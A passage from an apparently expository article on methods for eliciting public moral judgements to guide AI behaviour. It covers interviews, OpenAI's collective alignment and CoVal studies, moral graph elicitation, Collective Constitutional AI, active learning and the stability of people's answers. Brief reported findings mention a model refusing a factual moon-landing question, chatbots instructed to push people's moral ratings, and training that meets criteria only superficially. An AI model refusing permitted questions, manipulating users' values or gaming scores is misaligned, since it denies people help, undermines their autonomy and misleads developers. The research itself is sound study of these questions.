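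The interviews also revealed uncertainty and changes of mind that a survey recording only each person's three choices would have missed. Six of the 20 participants were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information might change their answer. Four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while discussing it. One of them had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

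The reasons people give in interviews may leave out considerations that influenced them, as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge. When participants chose among five descriptions of their own method, many said they had weighed the features, but they could not give exact weights. Many also confused the method they had used with the policy they would recommend. Interviews are also expensive. Participants received at least $20 each, so 60 choices cost at least $400, not counting the cost of analysing the transcripts.

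Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short interviews to surveys. They also mention questions in which the respondent fills in a blank to make two options equal. For example, one parent has a twelve-year-old who has been withdrawn for a month, and another has a child whom an adult stranger has asked to meet. How old would the second child have to be for the two parents' requests to be equally acceptable? The answer directly gives a trade-off between age and danger. But research on economic preferences has found that people make different trade-offs when they fill in blanks than when they choose between options, so a researcher shouldn't assume the two forms will give the same result.

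### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a project that combined several of these forms. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts whose right response may be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, rated some written criteria and added their own. GPT-4o wrote one of the responses in the ordinary way, and OpenAI generated the other three to express different opinions about how to answer.

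Participants could also mark a response as unacceptable, which a ranking alone can't show. In a sample record from the data OpenAI published on Hugging Face, the question was whether people should stop eating beef. The participant marked two responses as unacceptable because they imposed an opinion, and separately explained why another response was best.

OpenAI tested whether people's preferences matched its published Model Spec. Participants ranked responses without reading the Spec, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those GPT-5 Thinking produced by applying the Spec to the same responses. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated around the limits of acceptable speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

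The 80% figure doesn't mean that 80% of participants endorsed the Spec. The Spec is open to interpretation, and OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the document. The model might have ranked many responses as people do even without the Spec. Having the same model rank them without it would show how much of the agreement is due to the document.

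OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the participants' answers and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. In the other, a model wrote the proposals and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The automatic method can handle far more data, but it missed some subtleties. In one conversation, only the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

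OpenAI then adopted some proposals, deferred some, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Some proposals clarified unclear wording where participants already agreed with the Spec's intent. Others would have changed a principle, and OpenAI says it is less likely to change its higher-level rules. Its reviewers considered whether a more permissive rule could allow mass manipulation, whether a model could reliably identify a user's intent, and what was practical to deploy.

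Those are reasonable questions, but we can't answer them by asking people to rank responses to single prompts. A participant who approves of erotica in one conversation may not have thought about children's safety or emotional reliance, and one who would help the worried parent may not have considered that an abusive parent could send the same message.

The main limitation for contested cases is that OpenAI concentrated on preferences participants shared. It acknowledges that no default will satisfy everyone in some disagreements, and leaves those for later research. It also didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

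### Scoring responses with written criteria

In January 2026, OpenAI released the criteria from the same study. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains how participants produced them. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants saw six criteria and rated each from −10 to 10. Positive ratings were for things a response should do, negative ratings were for things it should avoid, and the size of the rating showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. The researchers removed poor-quality prompts and any unclear, contradictory or irrelevant criteria, which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

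Criteria can separate preferences that a ranking combines. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants' criteria included stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral tone instead of scolding the user, and both had positive average ratings. If someone ranked a stern refusal last, the ranking alone would not show whether they disliked the refusal or only its scolding tone.

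Hitzig and colleagues also used the criteria to score responses. Let *r* be a criterion's mean rating and *n* the number of people who rated it. A response that satisfies the criterion receives

*r* × *n*^(1/4)

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the weight grows slowly. Sixteen raters count for twice as much as one. The response's total, divided by the highest achievable total, is its score. With invented ratings for the parent's request:

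| Criterion | Mean rating | Raters | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what has made the parent worried | +5 | 16 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Tell the parent to contact the girl's school | +9 | 1 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| Explain how to hide the search from the girl | −3 | 16 | −3 × 2 = −6 |

The best possible response satisfies the first two criteria and avoids the third, for a total of 19. A response that asks about the worry but also explains how to hide the search gets 10 − 6 = 4, so its score is 4/19, or about 0.21.

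A response that only tells the parent to contact the school scores 9/19, or about 0.47, based on one person's rating. This can happen in the real data because only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. The other participants, who weren't asked, might have thought that contacting the school was a terrible idea. Showing each criterion to new raters would solve this better than adjusting the formula.

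Averaging also hides disagreement. The −3 for hiding the search could mean that all 16 people mildly disliked the idea, or that eight rated it +4 and eight rated it −10.

The release has two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including conflicting ones, and their ratings. On a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include the relevant Islamic context. CoVal-core merges similar criteria and keeps up to four highly rated ones per prompt that are supposed to be compatible. A response's core score is the share of these that it satisfies.

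Even the core criteria can conflict. One user asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the response should keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions, but it should also state that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Some parents would regard that statement as an opinion that contradicts the beliefs they wanted help explaining. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants, which makes it a poor record of a contested case.

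To test the scores, the researchers recruited 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, and used 140 of the prompts. Each person ranked three responses to a prompt: the original favourite, a version that a model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version it had rewritten only for general helpfulness and clarity. When two responses had different scores and the participant hadn't ranked them equal, they preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

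The scores did better at predicting the group's average ranking. For each prompt, the researchers measured concordance, the fraction of pairs that the scores put in the same order as the group. It averaged 0.75 for the full version and 0.76 for the core version, or about 2.3 of the three pairs. On the four original responses it was only 0.61 and 0.58, although the same people had supplied both the rankings and the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two results aren't directly comparable, because the sets of responses were so different.

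Individual choices are harder to predict partly because people disagree. If 65% of people prefer one response, a score that always picks that response will correctly predict only 65% of choices. If people split evenly, no single score can do better than 50%. Low accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the criteria are bad, and accuracy will be lowest on the most contested prompts.

Hitzig and colleagues accept that one score can't represent a split like this, and recommend reporting results for separate groups or with different weightings. They also list other limits. About 1,000 people and 1,000 prompts are too few to support strong claims about people in general. Some participants are better than others at putting what they want into words, and the six ready-made criteria may have steered them. Language models did much of the cleaning and merging, so their biases may have affected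 what was kept. Prompts with more criteria tend to produce lower scores, because there is more to satisfy. And a developer who trained a model to maximise the score might get long responses that meet every criterion only superficially.

### Asking for the values behind a verdict

Moral graph elicitation goes further by having people say what they care about when they make such choices. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* tested the procedure on 500 Americans, each of whom picked one of three prompts. The prompts involved a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters used at the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021.

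The procedure treats a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, as long as they matter for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second expresses a value. The steps are as follows, with invented details for the parent who wants to read the girl's messages:

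1. **Interview.** A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what the assistant should consider. If a participant replies with a slogan, such as "Children shouldn't have secrets", it asks what good the rule protects, when the participant faced a similar choice, or whom they admire for handling one well.
2. **Values card.** GPT-4 summarises the answers on a card with a title and a list of things to attend to. A card called "Watchful care" might list signs that the girl is frightened and moments when she might accept help. The participant edits it until it seems right.
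3. **Stories.** GPT-4 looks for cards that might be wiser versions of others and writes stories about people who move from one to the other. In one story, a parent who relied on "Watchful care" learns to make it easier for the girl to ask for help herself.
4. **Judgements.** Participants read three stories and say whether the person in each became wiser. They can answer yes, no or not sure.
5. **Graph.** If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the kind of situation it applies to.
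6. **Ranking.** The PageRank algorithm, which Google developed to rank web pages, finds the leading values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself has strong support.

In the last step, judgements build on one another. If people think "Watchful care" is wiser than "Strict supervision", and "Open door" is wiser than "Watchful care", both judgements count in favour of "Open door". In a simple vote, support for "Watchful care" would only count against "Open door".

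The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Almost all participants (97%) produced a card, and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. When participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair.

The procedure may also give more influence to people with relevant experience. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top when ranked by PageRank but fell slightly when ranked by direct votes. This is promising, but it concerns only one value on one prompt.

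The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 writes them to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a "yes" may partly reflect how persuasive the story is. The paper acknowledges this risk. It also reports that the graph contained only one small cycle (arrows that lead back to where they started) and treats the rarity of cycles as a sign of coherence. But if GPT-4's stories consistently favour certain values, the arrows will tend to point the same way whatever participants believe. Showing some participants the same two values in the opposite order would help to separate their judgement from the model's.

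The interview may also change the subject. Someone who begins with "Abortion is murder" ends up with a card about what to notice when advising a girl in distress, and may still think that abortion is murder. The paper says that such slogans are not values in its sense, and reports that people who began with ideological statements felt no less well represented than others, which is some evidence that they didn't feel tricked. But agreement on what to notice doesn't settle what the assistant should do, since two people could both endorse "Watchful care" and give opposite verdicts on the fifteen-year-old's messages.

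The method looks for agreement and leaves out conflicts it can't resolve, which made up about 4% of its comparisons. Those conflicts would especially interest someone studying contested cases. The paper also notes that the best values for an AI adviser may differ from those for a human one, and that nobody had yet trained a model on the graph.

### Asking for general statements

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model using principles from the public. They asked 1,002 American adults for rules that an AI chatbot should follow. On a website called Polis, participants added statements and voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes in total. The researchers kept 275 of the statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive entries.

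The researchers then chose statements that were popular with different kinds of people. A program sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers calculated the group-aware consensus of each statement *s*:

GAC(*s*) = *P*(agree | group A) × *P*(agree | group B)

A statement's score is the product of its support in each group, and here the program found two groups. The effective threshold for inclusion was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% support in both groups. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other would score only 0.475.

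The researchers turned the chosen statements into instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trained a model on them. They compared it with a model trained on the principles Anthropic uses for Claude. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's statements showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer some controversial questions that have a factual answer. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused.

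Voting on statements takes little effort, and the results show that public principles can change a model's behaviour. These principles help much less with contested cases, because the threshold removes statements that divide the two groups, and the principles that pass it can still conflict. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, and that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, or asking them to judge particular cases. They didn't examine which statements received the most "Pass / Unsure" votes, which might have helped identify some of the hardest questions.

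*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* criticises the method for producing vague principles, such as "The AI should always do the right thing". The paper's values cards give a model more guidance because they apply to particular situations and list what to attend to. Participants in moral graph elicitation also rated their process more highly than participants in two comparable Polis exercises rated theirs, but the designers of moral graph elicitation ran the comparison.

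### Combining the forms

A study of the parent's request could use several of these forms, since each is good at something different. It makes sense to start with perhaps a dozen interviews with parents and teenagers, because their answers will suggest details to vary, criteria to test and responses the researcher hadn't thought of. The main sample can then give verdicts, with "it depends" and "can't decide" among the options. For the cases that still divide people, a smaller group can rank the responses, mark any that are unacceptable, and rate criteria, including those other participants wrote.

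The order of the questions also matters. Keswani and colleagues saw people change their minds while explaining themselves, so asking for reasons first may change the verdict. One solution is to ask for the verdict, then the reasons, then the verdict again, and to keep both verdicts.

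## Finding the boundary with few questions

In a factorial study, each respondent sees a random selection of cases, many of which will be far from the point where that person's judgement changes. A researcher can find that point with fewer questions by choosing each case based on the respondent's earlier answers.

### Halving the range

Suppose a parent wants to secretly read all of a withdrawn child's messages, and a researcher writes a graded series of 15 cases that differ only in the child's age, from 10 to 17 in half-year steps. If a respondent accepts the search up to some age and rejects it from then on, there are 16 possible switching points, because she might also accept every case or none.

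Bisection always asks about the middle of the remaining range:

1. Age 13½: acceptable, so she switches somewhere above 13½.
2. Age 15½: unacceptable, so she switches below 15½.
3. Age 14½: acceptable.
4. Age 15: unacceptable, so her boundary is between 14½ and 15.

Each answer halves the number of possible switching points, so four answers reduce 16 possibilities to one. Asking about each age in order, starting at 10, would have taken 11 questions.

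Now suppose that one answer in five is wrong (an invented rate), perhaps because she misreads the age. All four answers are then right only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. The researcher also can't detect an error from the answers, because every possible set of four fits exactly one switching point. For example, if she rejects the search at 13½ by mistake, the next questions are about ages 11½, 12½ and 13. She correctly accepts all three, and the researcher wrongly concludes that she switches between 13 and 13½.

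An obvious remedy is to ask three times at each step and take the majority. If the three answers are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

and all four steps are right 0.896⁴ = 64% of the time. This costs 12 answers, or about nine on average if the researcher skips the third question whenever the first two answers agree.

Repeating a question in the same words doesn't give independent answers, though, because people may remember what they said. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020) found that about 20 minutes after answering a question, 60% of respondents could correctly reproduce their answer, and attributed 17% to memory. Neither a longer gap within the survey nor a task designed to interfere with memory reduced the effect. Someone who misunderstood the case will also probably misunderstand it again.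 In the extreme case, where the second and third answers copy the first, the researcher collects 12 answers and is still right only 41% of the time.

Asking about neighbouring ages is better because each one gives the respondent a new case to think about. Combining the answers requires a model of how the chance of acceptance changes with age.

### The logistic curve

A fixed error rate was unrealistic anyway, since people waver more over some cases than others. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that people changed their answers more often when a case was close to their own boundary. A logistic curve represents this pattern:

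P(accept at age *a*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*a* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the boundary, the age at which the respondent is equally likely to accept and reject, and *k* is its sharpness. Two people can have a boundary at 14 and still answer quite differently:

| Child's age | Sharp boundary (*k* = 1.5) | Vague boundary (*k* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 95% | 73% |
| 13 | 82% | 62% |
| 14 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 18% | 38% |
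| 16 | 5% | 27% |

Cases with a chance of acceptance near 50% are the best for locating *b*. For a given sharpness, the information an answer provides about *b* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is that chance. This is 0.25 at age 14 but only about 0.045 at age 12 if the boundary is sharp, so one answer about a fourteen-year-old provides more information than five about a twelve-year-old. The researcher can already predict the answer about the twelve-year-old with 95% confidence and will rarely learn anything from it.

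Those same cases don't help the researcher estimate *k*. At age 14, both respondents accept half the time, and they differ only at younger and older ages. The researcher needs answers from both sides of the boundary, because answers from one side fit several combinations of location and sharpness. For example, a sharp boundary at 14 and a vague one at 18 both give 95% acceptance at age 12, but at age 16 they give 5% and 73%.

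Sharpness matters because a person with a vague boundary finds a wide range of cases borderline. Estimating one person's sharpness, *k*, takes many answers, so researchers may have to assume that similar respondents have the same sharpness. They can't infer *k* from the share of the group that accepts each case, because that share also falls gradually when everyone has a sharp boundary in a different place.

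Another drawback of asking only about cases near 50% is that people find them hard to answer. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) treats ambiguous comparisons as inherently unreliable, and its method looks for informative questions that people can still answer confidently.

### Several dimensions at once

With two or more dimensions, there is no single range to halve. A common solution is to put a weighted score, or utility, like the one used earlier for kidney patients, into the logistic curve. For age and secrecy, this could be:

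*U* = 2 − *w*₁ × (years over 12) − *w*₂ × (secrecy)

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*))

Secrecy is 0 if the parent tells the child beforehand, ½ if afterwards, and 1 if never. The boundary is the set of cases where *U* = 0.

Since the weights are unknown, the researcher keeps a list of possible weights and a probability for each. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities: the respondent cares only about age (*w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 0), only about secrecy (*w*₁ = 0, *w*₂ = 4), or about both (*w*₁ = ½, *w*₂ = 2). They predict these chances of acceptance:

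| Case | Only age | Only secrecy | Both | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 16, told beforehand | 12% | 88% | 50% | 0.32 bits |
| Age 14, told beforehand | 50% | 88% | 73% | 0.09 bits |
| Age 14, told afterwards | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Age 16, never told | 12% | 12% | 12% | 0 |

The last column measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. The calculation starts from the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer:

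*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information from a case is then

*I* = *H*(average *p*) − average *H*(*p*)

where both averages run over the possible weights. Subtracting the average *H*(*p*) removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the researcher knew the weights.

A case is useful when the possible weights lead to different predictions. For the sixteen-year-old whose parent tells her beforehand, the average *p* is 50%, so the first term is 1. The three values of *H*(*p*) are 0.53, 0.53 and 1, which average 0.68, leaving 0.32 bits. For the fourteen-year-old whose parent tells her afterwards, the average *p* is also 50%, but *p* is 50% under every set of weights, so the answer gives no information about them.

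The researcher therefore asks about the sixteen-year-old, and the respondent accepts. The researcher multiplies the probability of each possibility by the chance that she would accept if it were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Since the three possibilities started equally likely, this means dividing 0.12, 0.88 and 0.50 by their sum, 1.50. The probability that she cares only about age falls from 33% to 8%, that she cares only about secrecy rises to 59%, and that she cares about both stays at 33%. If she then rejects a secret search for a twelve-year-old, the probability that she cares only about secrecy rises to about 75%.

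Researchers call this active learning. Real applications need many more than three sets of weights. For example, the simulations in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) keep 200 sets and pick the best of 50 randomly drawn questions in each round.

### Active learning of moral preferences

Active learning can reduce the number of questions needed only if its assumptions about the respondent are roughly right. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated respondents in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. In the basic version, each respondent had a random weight for each of 3 to 15 features and always chose the case with the higher utility. The researchers estimated the weights from 5 to 50 comparisons, then checked how well the estimates predicted the respondent's choices in 1,000 new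 comparisons. They ran each setting with 50 simulated respondents.

The researchers compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. One asks the question closest to the current estimate of the boundary, and the other, a Bayesian method, asks the question it expects to be most informative. When all the assumptions held, both beat random questions in every setting. They then changed the simulated respondents to break those assumptions.

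Some respondents changed their weights after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons, for example by dropping every feature except the most important one. With five features and a change after ten comparisons, the Bayesian method was outperforming random questions again within about ten more comparisons. With ten features and a later change, both kinds of active learning did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes worse. Their questions were based on answers that no longer reflected the respondent's preferences.

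When other respondents used if-then rules, such as giving priority to patients over 50 whatever their exact age, but the researchers still fitted a weighted sum, active learning had at most a marginal advantage over random questions, and with few features it was sometimes worse. It could handle a few interactions between features, but its advantage shrank when there were many interactions or when respondents used features that the researchers hadn't recorded. This is a serious problem for moral judgements, because half of the people in the kidney interviews reasoned in ways that fixed weights can't express.

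The effect of noise depended on its source. If noise affected only the final choice, so that errors were most likely on close calls, the Bayesian method kept its advantage even with a lot of noise. If the respondent's weights varied from one question to the next, the method had almost none.

Keswani and colleagues point out that real moral preferences may be more complex than any they simulated, and call for studies with people. In a pilot, a researcher could give half the respondents random cases and the other half actively chosen ones, then ask everyone about the same held-out cases. If the active method doesn't predict those answers better, random cases are the safer choice.

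Another assumption is that people can always choose. Flanigan and Si simulated people who were sometimes undecided but had to answer anyway. When undecided, they tossed a coin, followed their most important feature, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The error in the weights estimated from their answers was 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. On average, decisions based on those weights were nearly as good as the best available, but the worst lost 17% to 39% of the largest possible difference in utility.

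Accepting "undecided" as an answer worked much better than forcing a choice. On a scale where the largest possible error is 2, the error with moderate indecision fell below 0.05 after about 25 comparisons. After 100 comparisons, it was still 0.16 with forced choices under ideal conditions, and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. An undecided answer shows that the case is close to the boundary, while a choice shows only which side it is on. Flanigan and Si assume that people report indecision fairly accurately, and acknowledge that real respondents might overuse the option to avoid effort. Asking respondents to distinguish between being torn and not caring made almost no difference, so one "can't decide" option may be enough for this purpose.

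### Letting a language model ask the questions

The methods above need a list of dimensions in advance, but a language model can write its own questions and follow up on considerations that nobody listed. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* on article recommendations, rules for valid email addresses, and the moral question of when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

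For the moral question, 121 people spent up to five minutes explaining their views. About 30 wrote a paragraph, and the others answered questions from GPT-4, which could see the conversation so far. Depending on the group, it asked about concrete cases (stealing from a large corporation to feed your family), yes-or-no questions (is it ethical if you can afford the bread but the shop is closed?) or open questions (how does extreme hunger affect the ethics?). Everyone then judged a set of new scenarios, and GPT-4 predicted their verdicts from what they had written.

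All three kinds of question led to better predictions than knowing nothing about the person. None was significantly better than the paragraph, although a modest advantage could easily go undetected in groups of 30. The researchers also tested the methods on simulated participants that followed Kantian, utilitarian or other moral theories. In the moral task, the simulations did not predict which methods would work best with real people.

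GPT-4 was simply prompted to ask the most informative question, and did not calculate how much information each question was expected to provide. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) adds this calculation, using the language model's own predictions of how a person might answer. This did substantially better than prompting alone at 20 Questions and at working out users' preferences. Contested moral cases are harder to model than those tasks, and a language model's predictions about people may be poor there.

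A more direct test of interviews gave a discouraging result. For *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour. It asked ten questions, one on each of ten psychological topics, and then three to five follow-ups based on the answers. The participants also answered 25 dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers:

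| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full interview | 40.0% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The interview added almost nothing. Among the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, accuracy was 40.2% with adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To find out why, Su and colleagues had another AI model examine the wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The same interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types, so they contained information about them, but not the kind needed to predict a choice. Someone can talk at length about loyalty and independence without revealing whether they think a parent should read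 a fifteen-year-old's messages. The study is small, but it is a good reason to ask people about concrete cases similar to those the researcher wants to predict.

### Leading questions

An interviewer that writes its own questions can also influence the answers. *SparkMe* (2026), which presents an AI interviewer, defines a question as leading if it introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the person's answer. "Would you still allow the search, even though it will destroy her trust?" presupposes that the girl will find out and stop trusting her parent. "That's a very caring answer" shows the respondent which verdict the interviewer prefers.

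The rule against new content can't apply strictly here, because every new case adds something, such as a different age or a message from a stranger. The researcher can still state each addition as a neutral fact in the case description and keep the interviewer from arguing about its importance.

The evidence on how much an AI interviewer influences people is mixed. Li and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4's questions changed later judgements, but they compared the share of each group that said yes, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of 200 adults, reports that discussing a dilemma with a chatbot temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards a personal focus, even though the chatbot was meant only to help them think. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports longer-lasting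 changes among 53 people who talked to a chatbot instructed to push their moral ratings up or down.

For the parent's request, it is safer to have the language model choose from cases that people have already checked for neutral wording. The model can still suggest new dimensions for the researcher to write up. This is less flexible, but respondents who reach the same case read the same words.

### Missing a second boundary

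Bisection and the logistic curve both assume that acceptance changes in only one direction along a dimension, which may be false. In the five-step danger series from earlier, with a parent who will tell the girl before reading her messages, a respondent might reject the search if the girl is behaving as usual or is only withdrawn, and accept it once there is news of an online contact. But if an adult stranger has asked to meet the girl, the same respondent may reject the search again, thinking the assistant should send the parent to the police instead.

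Bisection starts with step 3, which she accepts, moves to step 2, which she rejects, and stops without testing step 5. Choosing questions by expected information also skips step 5 if more danger counts in favor of accepting the search under every set of weights on the list. All of them then predict that she will accept step 5, so asking about it appears to add no information.

*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a similar danger in optimisation, where asking only about the current best solution can leave the search stuck on one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

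Stopping rules can also hide the problem. *VISTA* (2026) infers people's values from a few survey answers, and stops when the best remaining question is expected to yield less than a set fraction of the information expected from the best question at the start. This avoids wasting respondents' time, but the expected information depends on the model. If the model can't represent a second boundary, it will seem that there are no useful questions left.

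A simple protection is to choose some questions at random. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) uses a related idea. Its program searches for questions with high expected information using an "epsilon-greedy" strategy, which usually follows the best option found so far but sometimes tries a random one. For the parent's request, the researcher could draw one question in five at random from the whole set of cases, including the extreme ones. If the model predicts that 95% of people will accept the search at step 5, but only 70% of those who get that question by random draw accept it, the model needs to allow for a second change of direction.

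Estimating the acceptance share directly also requires random questions. Suppose 100 people begin the age series at 13½ and 50 of them accept. Only those 50 are asked about age 15½, and 20 of them accept. The share among people who answered is 40%, but if everyone who rejected the search at 13½ would also reject it at 15½, the true share is 20%. Choosing a fifth of the questions at random and analysing them separately avoids this bias and gives other researchers data for testing a different model.

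## Testing whether a judgement holds

A few well-chosen questions can place a respondent's boundary at age fourteen and a half. They can't show whether she would put it there again next week, or would have put it there if the questions had come in a different order. A researcher can find out by changing one thing at a time and asking again:

1. Repeat the case a week later in the same words.
2. Reverse the order of the cases.
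3. Reword the request without changing what happens.
4. Change the response scale, for example from yes or no to a rating from 1 to 7.
5. Add a fact that the respondent did not have.
6. Give her time to reflect.

The first test is to repeat the question unchanged, because this shows how often answers change when nothing else does. Suppose 15 of 100 respondents change their verdict when the question is repeated unchanged, and 25 do when it is reworded. The rewording then explains only about 10 of the 25 changes. A new fact or more thought may give respondents a good reason to change their minds, but a new order, wording or scale does not.

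### Repeating the case

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy choices and three to divide people. They swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

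For the larger of the two studies, the researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. They showed each repeated pair twice per session. They measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. A person who always chooses the same patient scores 100%, and the minimum is 50%. Someone who tossed a coin twenty times would score about 59% on average, so the measure slightly overstates the stability of people who are guessing.

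On the easy pairs, average stability was at least 99%. On the divisive pairs it was lower:

| Split between the two patients | Average stability | Mean time for a person's usual choice | Mean time for the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% to 37% | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| 53% to 47% | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| 72% to 28% | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

Participants therefore departed from their usual choice in 12% to 14% of their answers. A single retest would show changes more often, because either of the two answers could be the unusual one. Someone with 86% stability gives different answers on two random occasions 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. Stability on the divisive pairs ranged from 50% to 100% across participants, which brings the average rate of changed answers down to about 20%. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on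 all six pairs.

In the smaller study, with 19 people in the analysis, stability was 90% to 95% on the three pairs meant to be divisive, but two of those pairs did not divide people much.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Answers that took at least nine seconds were no more stable than answers in general, and on the divisive pairs people took longer when they went against their usual choice. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since the patients in one easy pair differed in all five features, yet answers to it were 99% stable.

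The best predictor of stability was how close the decision was for that person. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. On the divisive pairs, people's choices were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This evidence about difficulty is indirect, because the researchers inferred difficulty from people's choices and never asked how hard a decision felt, but it fits the longer response times.

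The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, while models of different people agreed 73% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues find this small gap surprising, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because each model of a person used data from all their sessions, ten times as much as a model of a single session. An artificial respondent that followed fixed rules perfectly produced session models that agreed only 89% of the time.

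The samples were small and mostly American, and nobody in them had a stake in the result. Still, researchers studying the parent's request should expect some wavering, especially near the boundary, where most questions fall when the method is adaptive. Wavering also distorts the acceptance share. Suppose 80% of people usually accept a search, 20% usually reject it, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. The recorded acceptance share will be 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 72%, so the case will look more contested than it is.

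### Reversing the order

The best-known experiments on how the order of cases affects judgements used versions of the trolley problem. In the "Switch" case, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In the "Push" case, the only way to save the five is to push one person in front of the boxcar. Most people think pushing the person is worse than diverting the boxcar.

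Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order of such cases affected professional philosophers about as much as other people. Their larger experiment, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Instead of Push, some saw a "Drop" case in which a lever drops the person through a trapdoor.

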